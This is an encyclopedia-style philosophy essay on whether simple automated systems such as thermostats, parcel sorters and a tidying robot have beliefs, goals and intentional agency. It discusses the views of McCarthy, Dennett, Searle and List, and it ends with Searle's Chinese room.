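# Whether simple automated systems have beliefs, goals and intentional agency

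## Four simple machines and what is said about them

People readily describe simple machines as if they had minds. They say that the thermostat thinks the room is cold, or that the lift knows somebody is waiting on the fourth floor. Whether such remarks are ever literally true is a question in the philosophy of mind. It also matters to the philosophy of action and to ethics, because on a common view anything that acts on beliefs and goals is an agent, and only agents can do right or wrong. Simple machines make the question easier to examine because nobody disputes how they work.

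### The fixed-rule sorter

A parcel depot has a conveyor belt with a scale under it and a movable arm just beyond the scale. The machine runs on one rule: if the scale reads more than 5 kg, the arm pushes the parcel into lane B; otherwise the arm stays put and the parcel rolls on into lane A. The machine does not detect where a parcel ends up, so if the arm jams, heavy parcels will keep rolling into lane A.

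A 6 kg parcel arrives. The scale reads 6, which is more than 5, so the parcel goes to lane B. Later the scale slips out of adjustment and reads 2 kg too high. A 4 kg parcel arrives, the scale reads 6 again, and this parcel goes to lane B too. The two episodes are identical from the scale's output onwards, even though the parcels have different weights.

Somebody at the depot might naturally say that the machine believed the second parcel was heavy. This explains why a light parcel went to lane B, and it predicts that the next 4 kg parcel will go there too, while a 2 kg parcel will not. But "the scale read 6" explains and predicts just as much without mentioning a belief. It is also doubtful that the machine wanted the parcel in lane B, since it would have sent it there even if the lane had been on fire. The parcel went to the wrong lane, and somebody's medicine may have arrived a day late,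 but nobody would blame the sorter except in the way one blames a flat tyre. Any real blame would fall on whoever should have adjusted the scale.

### Feedback, choice of means, learning

A thermostat adds feedback, because the heating it controls changes the temperature it measures. A thermostat set to 20 °C switches the heating on when the room falls a little below that temperature and off when the room rises a little above it. If somebody opens a window, the heating runs for longer, and the room still returns to about 20 °C unless the boiler can't keep up with the cold.

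Mental vocabulary fits a thermostat rather better. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* describes a thermostat from this stance as closing the switch at noon because it perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees Fahrenheit, wanted it to be 65, and had a suitable thought about closing the switch. The computer scientist John McCarthy was willing to credit a thermostat with exactly three beliefs.

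Still, the thermostat can do only one thing. If the boiler breaks, the switch stays closed and the room stays cold. A tidying robot has several options. It finds misplaced objects and puts them right by whatever route is open, driving round a chair if one is in its way. It is modelled on a robot that Christian List and Philip Pettit imagined in 2011, which sets fallen bottles upright. In a later discussion, Pettit says such a robot must cope with bottles of different sizes and shapes, at different distances and in different directions, using wheels, grippers and levers. To do that, it must in some sense register the particulars of each scene.

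The fourth machine is a trained sorter. It stands at the same kind of belt, but no engineer wrote its rule. Staff labelled several thousand past parcels "A" or "B", and a training procedure adjusted the numbers inside a classifier until its outputs mostly matched the labels. The engineers then froze those numbers and put the machine to work. In daily running it gets no more feedback than the fixed-rule sorter does. The four machines therefore can't be ranked on a single scale, because the trained sorter has learned but can't correct its course as the thermostat does, and the thermostat has never learned anything. This difference will matter because some theories tie belief to learning and others tie it to the control of behaviour.

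### Belief and desire

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as the attitude we have when we take something to be the case. This works for people, but "attitude" already suggests a mind. Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives definitions that can be applied to a machine. A belief, for him, represents how things are, while a desire represents a state to be brought about or ranks several such states. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, add that beliefs are commonly thought to be unified by their role in producing intentional action. Combining these two accounts, we can define a belief as a state that represents how things are and helps to guide behaviour. For the sorter, the question is only about factual beliefs, such as "this parcel is heavy", not judgements about what ought to happen to parcels.

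Theories differ over what belief requires. Dispositionalists identify belief with a pattern of actual and potential behaviour, and care little about inner representations. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), the dispositional theories of Robert Stalnaker and Ruth Barcan Marcus imply that even a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs, so long as it responded to changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goals. Eric Schwitzgebel's view is much more demanding. As *AI Wellbeing* describes it, an artificial system is determinately a believer only if it has conscious experiences, though a system without them could be a borderline case if it had the right behavioural and cognitive dispositions.

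The most widely held theory of desire defines it in terms of action. In its simplest version, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This is too broad, because a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter but does not desire to. Many philosophers therefore prefer a refined version, in which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The fixed-rule sorter arguably meets the simple definition, since it is disposed to put heavy parcels in lane B. It doesn't meet the refined one, because it has only one action and no state that represents what the action achieves. The tidying robot comes much closer to meeting it. A rival theory ties desire to pleasure, and under that theory none of the four machines would desire anything unless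 it could feel.

If beliefs and desires are both representations, the usual way to distinguish them is by their "direction of fit". The usual illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he puts in his basket. As Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention*, if the basket contains coffee where the list has tea, the shopper changes the basket, while the detective changes his list. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they have to match the world, whereas desires are like the shopper's list because the world has to match them.

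Philosophers dispute what the direction-of-fit metaphor means literally, and *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) rejects it as an account of how the two differ. It is still good enough for sorting the parts of a thermostat. If the sensor reads 17 °C in a room at 20 °C, the sensor needs fixing. If the set point (the value the thermostat keeps the temperature near) is 20 °C and the room is at 17 °C, the set point is fine and the room needs heating. The fixed-rule sorter has a reading that ought to match the parcel, but it has no value that the parcel ought to match. Its "5 kg" only marks where the rule divides parcels, since nobody is trying to get them to weigh 5 kg.

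A thing's function is what it was designed, selected or kept in use to do. The sorter's function is to put heavy parcels in lane B, which is enough to make its handling of the 4 kg parcel an error, whether or not anything in the machine had beliefs or wants. Goal-directed behaviour requires more than a function. It reaches an outcome across varied conditions by correcting or changing course. The thermostat does this to a limited extent, which is why feedback became central to one family of theories of purpose. The tidying robot does it to a greater extent, and the fixed-rule sorter does not do it at all.

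### Two meanings of "intentional"

In ordinary English, people do something intentionally when they do it on purpose. The word also has a technical meaning in philosophy. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) write, "Intentionality is aboutness": a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* connects the term with the Latin *tendere* and the image of a mind aimed at its objects like a bow, and warns against confusing it with intention. Intending is one of many states that are about something, as are hoping and fearing. For example, my belief that a parcel is heavy is about the parcel, though I do not hold that belief on purpose.

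We can ask whether the scale's "6" is about the parcel, and whether the sorter diverted the parcel on purpose. Someone could well answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

The phrase "intentional agent" combines both senses of "intentional". Such an agent acts on states that are about things. It must also be able to act intentionally, meaning on purpose, according to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard conception. Donald Davidson's early work connected the two. He held that having an intention consists in having a suitable desire and a suitable belief, and that to act intentionally is to act for the reason they supply. If that is right, behaviour that a belief and a desire produce in the right way is on purpose, and nothing more is required.

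### Intentional agents and moral agents

List defines an intentional agent in this way, as an entity that can act in a goal-directed manner on the basis of intentional states such as beliefs and desires. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) uses a stricter definition, on which an intentional agent both sets and pursues its goals, using intentions as well as beliefs and desires. It ranks this above the ability to learn and pursue goals, which even very simple programs for playing noughts and crosses have. The belief-desire view behind List's definition is still fairly widespread, but most philosophers of action now agree with Michael Bratman that intentions play a role in planning and guiding action that beliefs and desires cannot fill.

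How easily a machine meets either definition also depends on what it takes to have a belief. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, contrasts instrumentalist approaches, on which the right pattern of behaviour is enough, with approaches that require real internal representations. Dennett's approach is instrumentalist. List borrows Dennett's method but treats our need for the intentional stance to explain a system as evidence of agency, not as what makes the system an agent, much as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive but isn't what makes them able to.

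A moral agent is a being whose actions can be morally right or wrong. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, finds that definitions tend to stress the same features: moral agents can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong, others expect them to keep to moral standards, and they are responsible for what they do. On this view, young children, animals and lawnmowers are not moral agents.

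### The four claims

A sensible person looking at one of these machines might want to say all of the following:

1. It has beliefs about its surroundings.
2. It acts on a goal that somebody else gave it.
3. It is not an intentional agent.
4. It is not a moral agent.

The fourth claim follows from the third if every moral agent is an intentional agent. Brey includes this assumption in the standard conception, and *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also attributes it to Dennett. The third claim does not follow from the fourth, because infants and complex animals are intentional agents but not moral ones. The fourth claim can also be defended without the third, since on Brey's account a thermostat is not a moral agent if it cannot deliberate about right and wrong, whether or not it has beliefs. Some philosophers would reject the assumption that moral agents must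 be intentional agents. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, for example, argue that an artificial system could be a moral agent without having mental states.

Having beliefs and acting on a goal are also separate matters. On a generous theory, the sorter's reading is a belief because it tracks weight and guides the arm, but the machine has no goal state. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency describes a proposal by Barandiaran and colleagues that bacteria have the goal of staying in existence without representing that goal or anything else.

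A thermostat in a cold room has a reading that represents the room as being at 17 °C and a set point that represents the room as it is to be. Together they close the switch. If the reading is a belief and the set point is a desire, then the thermostat acts towards a goal on the basis of a belief and a desire, which makes it an intentional agent by List's definition. For a machine with both, the first two claims therefore imply that the third is false.

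The argument needs the goal to be a state inside the machine that does the work of a desire. If "its goal" means only what the machine is for, no contradiction follows, and the fixed-rule sorter escapes on just those grounds. The thermostat does not escape so easily, and the tidying robot less easily still. Philosophers have offered several ways out:

- The machine has no beliefs in the literal sense, because its states have only derived intentionality, meaning that they get from the people who make and use it; Dennett reports Jerry Fodor and John Searle as holding this about artefacts.
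- A belief needs more than a state that tracks the world and guides behaviour (Fred Dretske required learning), so the simplest machines have signals and no beliefs.
- The goal belongs to the designer or the user, and the machine has none of its own, which fits the doubt that Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, examines about whether a mere artefact could ever act of its own accord.
- Intentional agency takes more than beliefs and desires, such as separate intentions or goals that the agent has set for itself.
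- The machine is an intentional agent after all, of a very limited kind, and the third claim is the one to give up.
- Talk of a machine's beliefs and goals is a useful fiction, so the first two claims are not strictly true and cannot contradict the third.

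## The case that a thermostat has a few beliefs

A program that plans trips has to keep track of what travel agents and the airline's reservation computer know. Researchers who want to write such programs need an account of belief that covers machines as well as people. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) offers one, and his first example is the thermostat. Dennett came to a similar view from philosophy. Both would accept the first of the four claims as literally true of a thermostat, though each attaches conditions.

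### Legitimate and useful descriptions

McCarthy distinguishes whether a sentence like "the thermostat believes the room is too cold" is legitimate from whether it is useful. It is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. It is useful if it helps somebody understand the machine's structure, its past or future behaviour, or how to repair or improve it. Mental descriptions are most straightforward for machines we understand completely, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose workings we hardly know. McCarthy adds that such descriptions are perhaps never logically required, even for human beings.

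A description is informative only if it distinguishes the machine's present state from other states it might have been in, or from the states of other machines. "The thermostat believes the room is too cold" does this, because the thermostat would have been in a different state in a warmer room.

McCarthy also ascribes mental qualities one at a time. On his view, a machine may have beliefs without having beliefs about its beliefs or a sense of humour, and he declines to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities". This is a methodological choice, and it won't persuade anyone who thinks that belief is inseparable from consciousness.

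If we have the complete listing of a program, we can in principle find out what it will do by simulating it and its environment, without mentioning beliefs. McCarthy gives six reasons for mentioning them anyway. We can know the program without knowing its state at a given moment, and what we can find out about that state may be easiest to express as beliefs and goals. A simulation may run a billion times too slowly, or need facts about the environment that nobody has. Ascribing beliefs may let us make general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations could establish. A description in terms of beliefs may also be easier to understand than the listing, and it may be the best way to say how one program differs from another. Finally, the beliefs we ascribe are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging. A person can diagnose a false belief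 first, and then read only enough code to find out how the program came to have it.

His example is a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. If it won't run somebody's job, perhaps it believes that the user doesn't want to run anything, has just had a turn, or has no quota left. An operator can often test these guesses with surprisingly little knowledge of the code.

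McCarthy says that all six reasons concern the limits of what we can find out. He doesn't consider this a flaw, since people often describe computers at higher levels. A programmer, for example, need not think about transistors. But unlike a description in a programming language, which predicts everything that matters at its own level, a description in terms of beliefs always leaves gaps.

### Approximate theories

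McCarthy argues that a concept like belief has meaning only within an approximate theory, and that nobody can define it more precisely than the theory allows. This is his reply to detailed questions that seem to undermine talk of belief, such as which atoms make up the thermostat's belief, or whether it still believes that the room is cold while the switch is halfway through closing.

His sketch of this idea starts with a detailed theory T, in which s is the full state of the thing described. A rougher theory T′ has simpler states s′. Two conditions connect them:

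- ∀s (atp(s, T′) ⊃ ∃s′ corr(s, s′)). Whenever the rough theory applies to a detailed state s, some rough state s′ corresponds to it.
- ∀s ∀s′ (corr(s, s′) ⊃ f(s) = f′(s′)). When two states correspond, a quantity that both theories cover has the same value in each.

For a thermostat, T might describe how a metal strip bends, while T′ has only the states "believes it is too cold", "believes it is too hot" and "believes it is OK". The shared quantity f could be the message that goes to the furnace. If somebody melts the thermostat, T′ no longer applies.

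The rough theory may also contain functions that match nothing in the detailed one. The known examples involve counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been different. Let u depend on x, y and z, so that u is 3 when all three are 1, and u is 5 when x is 2 and the others stay at 1. Inside this theory, "if x were 2, u would be 5" is true, because it means changing x and leaving y and z alone. In the real world, someone could object that changing x would also have changed y. McCarthy gives the example of two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell. When they watch the film and agree, they rely on a shared theory of skiing, without having to imagine a whole alternative world.

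In the same way, "it would have called for heat if it had believed the room was cold" can be true in T′, even though no single arrangement of the metal corresponds to changing the belief and nothing else. (McCarthy uses the same device to define deliberate action.)

In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, McCarthy (1979) complains of a "Socratic inquisition" that demands a verdict on belief in every possible state of the world and rejects the concept when it gets none. *Approximate Objects and Approximate Theories* argues more generally that a sentence can be definitely true even if it contains an ill-defined concept. For example, nobody can say exactly which rocks belong to Mount Everest, but that doesn't make every statement about the mountain doubtful.

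This is a good answer to people who demand precise boundaries for the concept of belief, but it doesn't yet show that the concept is right for thermostats. A rough theory still has to fit the facts, since even astrology has definite answers to the questions that arise within it.

### What makes an ascription of beliefs good

If we know how a machine works, we can write down which beliefs go with which of its states. McCarthy uses a predicate B(s, p), which means that the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. He calls this a first-order structural definition because it refers to the machine's states and not to its behaviour. But one could write down any B, including one that assigns the machine absurd beliefs, and McCarthy thinks it impossible to give a general formula for the right B for every machine.

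He solves this by introducing a second predicate, β(W, M, B), which means that B is a good account of the beliefs of machine M in world W. This makes the definition of belief second-order, because β applies to predicates. "Good" means that B gives the machine the beliefs we would expect it to have, whether or not they are true. We can take the sentences p from any language that suits us, and the machine need not contain anything resembling them.

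A good B should meet these criteria as far as possible:

- The machine's beliefs include sufficiently obvious consequences of some of its other beliefs.
- They change in a reasonable way. New beliefs follow from old ones, arrive as messages or come from observation, and the whole set doesn't change too quickly.
- They are as consistent as possible, although we may sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to machines, as we do to people.
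- If some of them express goals ("It would be good if ..."), the machine does what it believes will achieve those goals. The more behaviour B explains in this way, the better.
- If the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless we also give it a goal that involves lying.
- Sometimes they include beliefs about the machine itself, for instance that it doesn't know how to fly to Boston.
- They are economical. If fewer beliefs account for the same outputs and changes of state, we prefer fewer, so a stone gets none. We also prefer a B that fits a whole family of machines.

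If several different Bs pass, McCarthy proposes that the machine believes p only if p counts as a belief under every reasonably good B. He expects serious rivals to be rare, and compares finding a B to breaking a cipher. We can rarely prove that a solution is unique, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short.

### Three beliefs and one goal

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heating off at one degree above the chosen temperature and on at one degree below, and in between it leaves the heating as it was. The simplest way of ascribing beliefs to it gives it three possible beliefs about the room (too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. It has no opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on. It doesn't believe that it believes anything. It also has no concept of "too cold", because those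 words belong to our language, not to the thermostat.

These beliefs meet the criteria fairly well. They come from observation and lead to action that serves the goal. They are also consistent. McCarthy explains this by saying that they are independent of one another, which is odd, because "too hot" and "too cold" exclude each other. A better explanation is that the thermostat never holds two of its beliefs at once. The beliefs also meet the criterion about obvious consequences, but only because we chose a language so limited that none of the three sentences follows from another.

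The third belief may be unnecessary. A thermostat that believed neither "too cold" nor "too hot" would also leave the heating alone, so a B with two beliefs seems to explain everything that a B with three does. The simpler B is more economical, and the criterion, taken strictly, favours it. McCarthy also considers a richer B, on which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He isn't sure which version is better, except that we need beliefs about the actual temperature to consider errors in the thermometer. The exact number of beliefs hardly matters, but it is a little worrying that so few facts about the thermostat settle it.

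He concedes that ascribing beliefs to a single thermostat has a modest benefit. The benefit is greater for thermostats as a class, because the ascribed beliefs stay the same while the mechanisms for measuring temperature vary.

Mental language was more useful in McCarthy's own house, where thermostats on two floors controlled the flow of hot water and a third controlled the furnace. One day it was too hot upstairs. The upstairs thermostat might have mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat might have mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. It turned out that neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to turn off the water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck. With words like "believed", "tried" and "couldn't", people can distinguish faults of sensing from faults of acting before they open the equipment.

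Mental terms also help to describe what the system lacked. It couldn't turn off the water, but nothing in it registered this, so there is no reason to say it knew. The household worked around the fault by switching everything off until the house cooled, then letting both parts warm up together. The system was physically capable of doing the same, but it lacked the knowledge and the will to do so.

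If somebody cuts the wires between a thermostat and its furnace, McCarthy would still like to say that the thermostat knows the room is too cold. Saying so helps with the repair, because if the thermostat is right about the room, the fault must lie further along. He justifies this by saying that we may think of the object as a broken temperature control system, not just a collection of parts. But if a belief has to help guide behaviour, the thermostat's state no longer qualifies on its present effects, since it has none. To still call it a belief, we have to say that its function is to guide the furnace, and somebody looking only at the present state of the parts might not be able to discover that function.

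### One belief for the sorter

Searle objected to crediting thermostats with beliefs. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) replies that he never meant that all machinery has beliefs, and that telephones, light switches and calculators do not. He argues that we should ascribe beliefs to a system only where they are the best way to express what somebody knows about it, and where they satisfy axioms like the ones above. For example, we can tell a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot.

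Is the fixed-rule sorter more like a thermostat or a light switch? We can define B so that the sorter believes "there is something heavy on the scale" whenever the reading is above 5 kg. Adding a second belief, "this parcel is light", for lower readings would be unjustified, because the reading is also below 5 kg when the belt is empty. The sorter's one belief comes from observation, ends when the parcel leaves the scale, and has no other belief to contradict.

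A goal is harder to justify. The sorter has no goal state, and its arm would move in the same way whatever goal we attributed to it, so it is simpler to leave the goal out. McCarthy seems to accept this, since he is not convinced that attributing beliefs always requires attributing goals. By his method, the sorter has at most one belief and no goal.

Attributing even one belief to the sorter may not be useful. When light parcels end up in lane B, we can say that the sorter believed they were heavy, and when heavy ones end up in lane A, that it recognised them but couldn't move its arm. The same distinction between a false belief and a failure to act helped with the stuck valve. But everyone at the depot knows about the scale, so they can draw the distinction just as well by saying "the scale reads too high" or "the arm has jammed".

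A light switch could meet the criteria too, if B assigned its "on" position the belief that somebody wants light. Light switches don't count as having beliefs because nobody needs to describe them this way, but that need depends on what a person already knows. A new employee might therefore be right to say the sorter has a belief, while an engineer who knows how it works might be equally right to deny it.

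### Dennett's three stances

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett 1971) distinguishes three stances, or ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of nature and the thing's physical state, roughly as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. From the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing will work as designed, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, we have to go back to the physical stance.

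In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) sets out the steps of the intentional stance. First, we decide to treat a thing as a rational agent. Next, we work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what desires it ought to have. Finally, we predict that it will act to further its goals based on its beliefs. The beliefs it ought to have are mostly truths that are relevant to its interests and available through its experience. A thermostat in a room that has just warmed up ought to believe that the room has reached the desired temperature, so we predict that it will turn off the boiler.

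In 1971 Dennett said that our predictions would be the same whether we called the states of such systems beliefs or "Intentional whatnots", and he did not claim that the systems really have beliefs. Ten years later he made the much stronger claim that anything whose behaviour we can predict "reliably and voluminously" by attributing beliefs and desires to it is a believer in the fullest sense of the word.

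This seems to make everything a believer, even the lectern in a lecture room. Dennett excludes the lectern because the strategy gives us no predictive power that we didn't already have. We could suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and predict that, being rational, it will stay put. But we already knew that it would do nothing, and we invented the beliefs and desires to fit.

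But an engineer could say the same about a thermostat. Dennett admits that the intentional description of a thermostat helps people with little mechanical aptitude, and that engineers can manage without it. Yet he finds it intolerable that something could be a believer to one observer but not to a cleverer one. McCarthy's requirement that a description must distinguish one state from another gives a better reason to exclude the lectern. Its supposed belief never changes, no matter who is looking, while the thermostat's states change with the room's temperature.

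### The Martians

Robert Nozick turned the point about engineers into an objection. He imagined Martians who understand us as well as engineers understand thermostats. They could predict what everybody on Wall Street will do by calculating the motions of particles, without mentioning beliefs. If a thermostat has no beliefs from the engineers' point of view, we apparently have none from the Martians'.

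Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. They could watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone, but they would not see that countless other movements, by him or somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett compares this with failing to see that different devices can serve as the spark plug in an engine.

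He then imagines a contest in which a human and the Martian predict what will happen next. A woman answers the telephone and asks whether her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. Without the concepts of belief and desire, he would find the human's success miraculous. Dennett points out that his own story has a flaw, because the Martian must already treat his opponent as having beliefs in order to compete. In Dennett's view, this shows that intelligent beings can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and one another.

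So we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offers a test for whether a pattern is real. Suppose a picture is made of 900 black or white dots. We can always transmit it by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of black and white bars with a few stray dots, we can describe the bars and list the exceptions, which takes fewer bits. A pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, whether or not anyone can come up with it. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how much realism about beliefs this involves, and proposes a stricter test based on how simple a program could faithfully interpret the physical system as having the pattern.

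Dennett's reply to Nozick works better for stockbrokers than for thermostats, because no practical description that leaves out beliefs captures what all the ways of ordering shares have in common. Somebody who tracked every atom in one thermostat might fail to see that another, built quite differently, would do the same job, but engineers don't usually describe thermostats that way. "It calls for heat below 19 °C and stops above 21 °C" covers both thermostats and is as short as any sentence about beliefs. The design stance therefore already captures the real pattern they share. Bennett largely sides with Dennett, but for a similar reason he would allow talk of beliefs only where it unifies otherwise disparate episodes.

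### "The A is too F"

Dennett at first allows the thermostat more beliefs than McCarthy does. He gives it about half a dozen, including beliefs about whether the boiler is on, and somewhat fewer desires. He then withdraws most of these because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and with different attachments the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He argues that it can believe only that "the A is too F", where nothing inside the device determines what A and F are.

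He then improves the thermostat step by step. He gives it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that somebody can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. He also gives it more tasks, such as choosing the fuel, finding the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping. Each addition gives its internal states more connections with the world and with one another, and a device with these connections would be of little use for controlling something else, such as a train.

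The additions therefore narrow what "A" and "F" could stand for. In the end we can't think of any other setting in which the device would work, so we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this very room. Dennett adds that other interpretations always remain possible in principle, and that there is "no magic moment" at which a simple thermostat turns into something that really represents the world. The difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree, but it is so large that understanding the first tells us very little about the second.

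Among the other machines, this account distinguishes the tidying robot from the sorter. The robot's camera, wheels and grippers suit it to rooms full of objects, and nobody could use it to regulate a water tank. But the sorter's scale sends a number to a rule, and if we replaced the scale with a thermometer, the same rule would separate warm parcels from cold ones. So if the sorter has a belief, it is hardly more than "this A is F".

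Dennett's point also bears on McCarthy's claim that serious rival interpretations will be rare. If interpreting a system is like breaking a cipher, a thermostat is like a very short message, which can have several solutions. Suppose one B assigns the thermostat beliefs about a room and an equally good B assigns it beliefs about a tank. By McCarthy's rule, it has only the beliefs that both assign, so it has none about rooms or tanks. His definition can avoid this because β(W, M, B) includes the world W, and in our world the device is on a living-room wall, connected to a boiler. Similarly, Dennett holds that the thermostat's belief is about the particular boiler it is attached to. Both therefore rely on facts outside the device to determine what its states are about.

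### Why bother, if engineers don't need it?

In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy (1983) says he chose the thermostat because we can understand it without the concept of belief. If thermostats were all we had to think about, he argues, we wouldn't bother with the concept. We also wouldn't bother with numbers if every collection had exactly one member, yet we start the number system with 0 and 1 because it works better that way. A theory of belief can include its simplest cases for the same reason, with a stone as 0 and a thermostat as 1.

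McCarthy compares leaving thermostats out of a theory of belief to leaving 0 and 1 out of arithmetic. We can say exactly what goes wrong in arithmetic without those numbers, but he doesn't name any law of psychology that would fail without thermostats, and in 1979 he regretted that he had no formal theory to offer. Still, the comparison makes it plausible that the principle that a system "will do what it thinks will achieve its goals" applies to thermostats, time-sharing systems and dogs, and it isn't obvious where between them we should stop applying it.

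McCarthy's other answer is that most people aren't engineers. The instructions for an electric blanket warned that if the control was on a radiator, it would "think" the room was hot and make the bed too cold. He would have left out the quotation marks. He also imagines a climate controller that knows what temperature each member of the family likes and works out compromises. If the room is uncomfortable, perhaps the controller has confused you with Grandpa, or it considers Grandpa more important and expects him to come in. A child who couldn't read the technical appendix could still say, "Tell it Grandpa's not here now." Here the designers would use mental terms too, since they would have written the specification in them.

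The climate controller is a much better example than the blanket. A description can help people without being literally true, as one of Dennett's own examples shows. An electrician told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground, but can sometimes be tricked into taking a second-best path. Thinking this way helped the electrician protect a water pump. Few people would conclude that lightning has desires, and it is hard to see why the blanket's instructions should be truer than the electrician's explanation. Dennett declines to separate things that really have beliefs from things we merely treat as having them, because he thinks the task would be endless or the line arbitrary.

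### Where McCarthy and Dennett differ

McCarthy thought Dennett's reasons for ascribing mental qualities to machines were very similar to his own, but he wanted criteria for ascribing particular beliefs to particular machines. For instance, he thought Dennett credited chess programs with too much, since the programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general.

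Dennett starts from how well we can predict a system by attributing beliefs to it, and he counts an internal state as a representation only because it helps regulate a system that can be predicted this way. McCarthy starts from internal states, because a belief may never show in behaviour. For example, a person may think someone is thick-headed but be too polite to say so. In his comments on Dennett's lecture, McCarthy calls Dennett's justification perhaps "overly pragmatist" and asks for more analysis of how machines and brains physically represent beliefs.

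Dennett and McCarthy's disagreement about goals matters most for the four claims. Dennett's strategy treats a thing as a rational agent, so anything that counts as a believer under it also has desires and acts on them. By List's definition, that makes it an intentional agent, and the third claim is false of it. McCarthy thinks Dennett asks for more complete structures than necessary in order to convince sceptics, which is like starting the number system with 2. If beliefs can occur without goals, the sorter could have its one belief and still not be an agent. The thermostat differs from the sorter because McCarthy gives it a goal and says that it acts accordingly.

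## The case that a machine's states mean only what its users mean

The ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon only because people who have heard of him use them to say something about him. Dennett and Haugeland use this example to explain derived intentionality. A belief about Napoleon seems different, because nobody has to read or use it for it to be about him. Philosophers who think this difference is real say that beliefs have original (or intrinsic) intentionality, which means they don't get their aboutness from anything else.

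It is tempting to put all machines on the same side as the ink. An encyclopedia contains information only because people made it for their own use. If we load it into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user may think there is somebody at the other end, but the computer is still a tool. A chess program has something like goals, and some of its states represent positions on the board, yet it too seems to be only a more elaborate tool or toy. Dennett and Haugeland remark that this line of thought has convinced many people although it isn't really an argument. We can turn it into one:

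1. A belief is about something in its own right, whatever anybody else takes it to mean.
2. The states of a thermostat or a sorter are about something only because people designed the machine, or use it, for some purpose.
3. Therefore, those states are not beliefs.

If this is right, these machines don't literally have beliefs, and we can deny that they are intentional agents without contradicting ourselves. But the argument needs both premises. The sentence about Napoleon has meaning even though that meaning is derived, so besides showing that a machine's states have derived meaning, we need a reason to think that a belief can't get its meaning that way.

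### Searle on the thermostat

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues that taking McCarthy's claim about thermostats seriously would mean accepting that "the hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in exactly the sense that our spouses and children do. Real beliefs have content and a direction of fit, and they can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious. Searle thinks the thermostat is obviously not a candidate for having beliefs of this kind.

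Searle admits that he is asserting this without argument. He thinks the study of the mind starts from certain facts, including the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that implies otherwise is false. McCarthy would hardly accept this, since he and Searle disagree about whether thermostats lack beliefs. Searle's list of features doesn't settle much either. McCarthy ascribes mental qualities one at a time, so he never suggested that a thermostat could be anxious or superstitious, and a thermostat's reading does seem to have a direction of fit.

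Searle explains why we say that an automatic door "knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell". Our tools serve our purposes, so "in artifacts we extend our own intentionality", and we naturally describe them in mental terms whether or not those descriptions are true. He also warns that if thermostats have beliefs, a theory of belief can't explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. An observer can describe even a stomach as taking in information and transforming it. If what counts as mental depended on the observer, we could treat hurricanes as mental and people as non-mental, so Searle concludes that the difference must lie in the things themselves.

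He set out a more formal argument in the BBC's Reith Lectures, in *Beer Cans & Meat Machines* (1984), and in the corresponding book chapter, *Can Computers Think?*. McCarthy's thermostat is his favourite example of the exaggerated claims that he intends to refute. The argument goes as follows:

1. Syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shapes) is not enough for semantics (what the symbols mean).
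2. Syntax is all that defines a computer program.
3. Minds have semantics, because thoughts are about things.
4. Therefore, no program is enough by itself to give a system a mind.

Searle adds the premise that brains cause minds, and infers that anything else that caused a mind would need causal powers at least equal to a brain's.

Searle's well-known illustration is the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more symbols, which they call questions. The man follows the rules so well that the symbols he passes back read like a native speaker's answers, but he doesn't understand a word of them.

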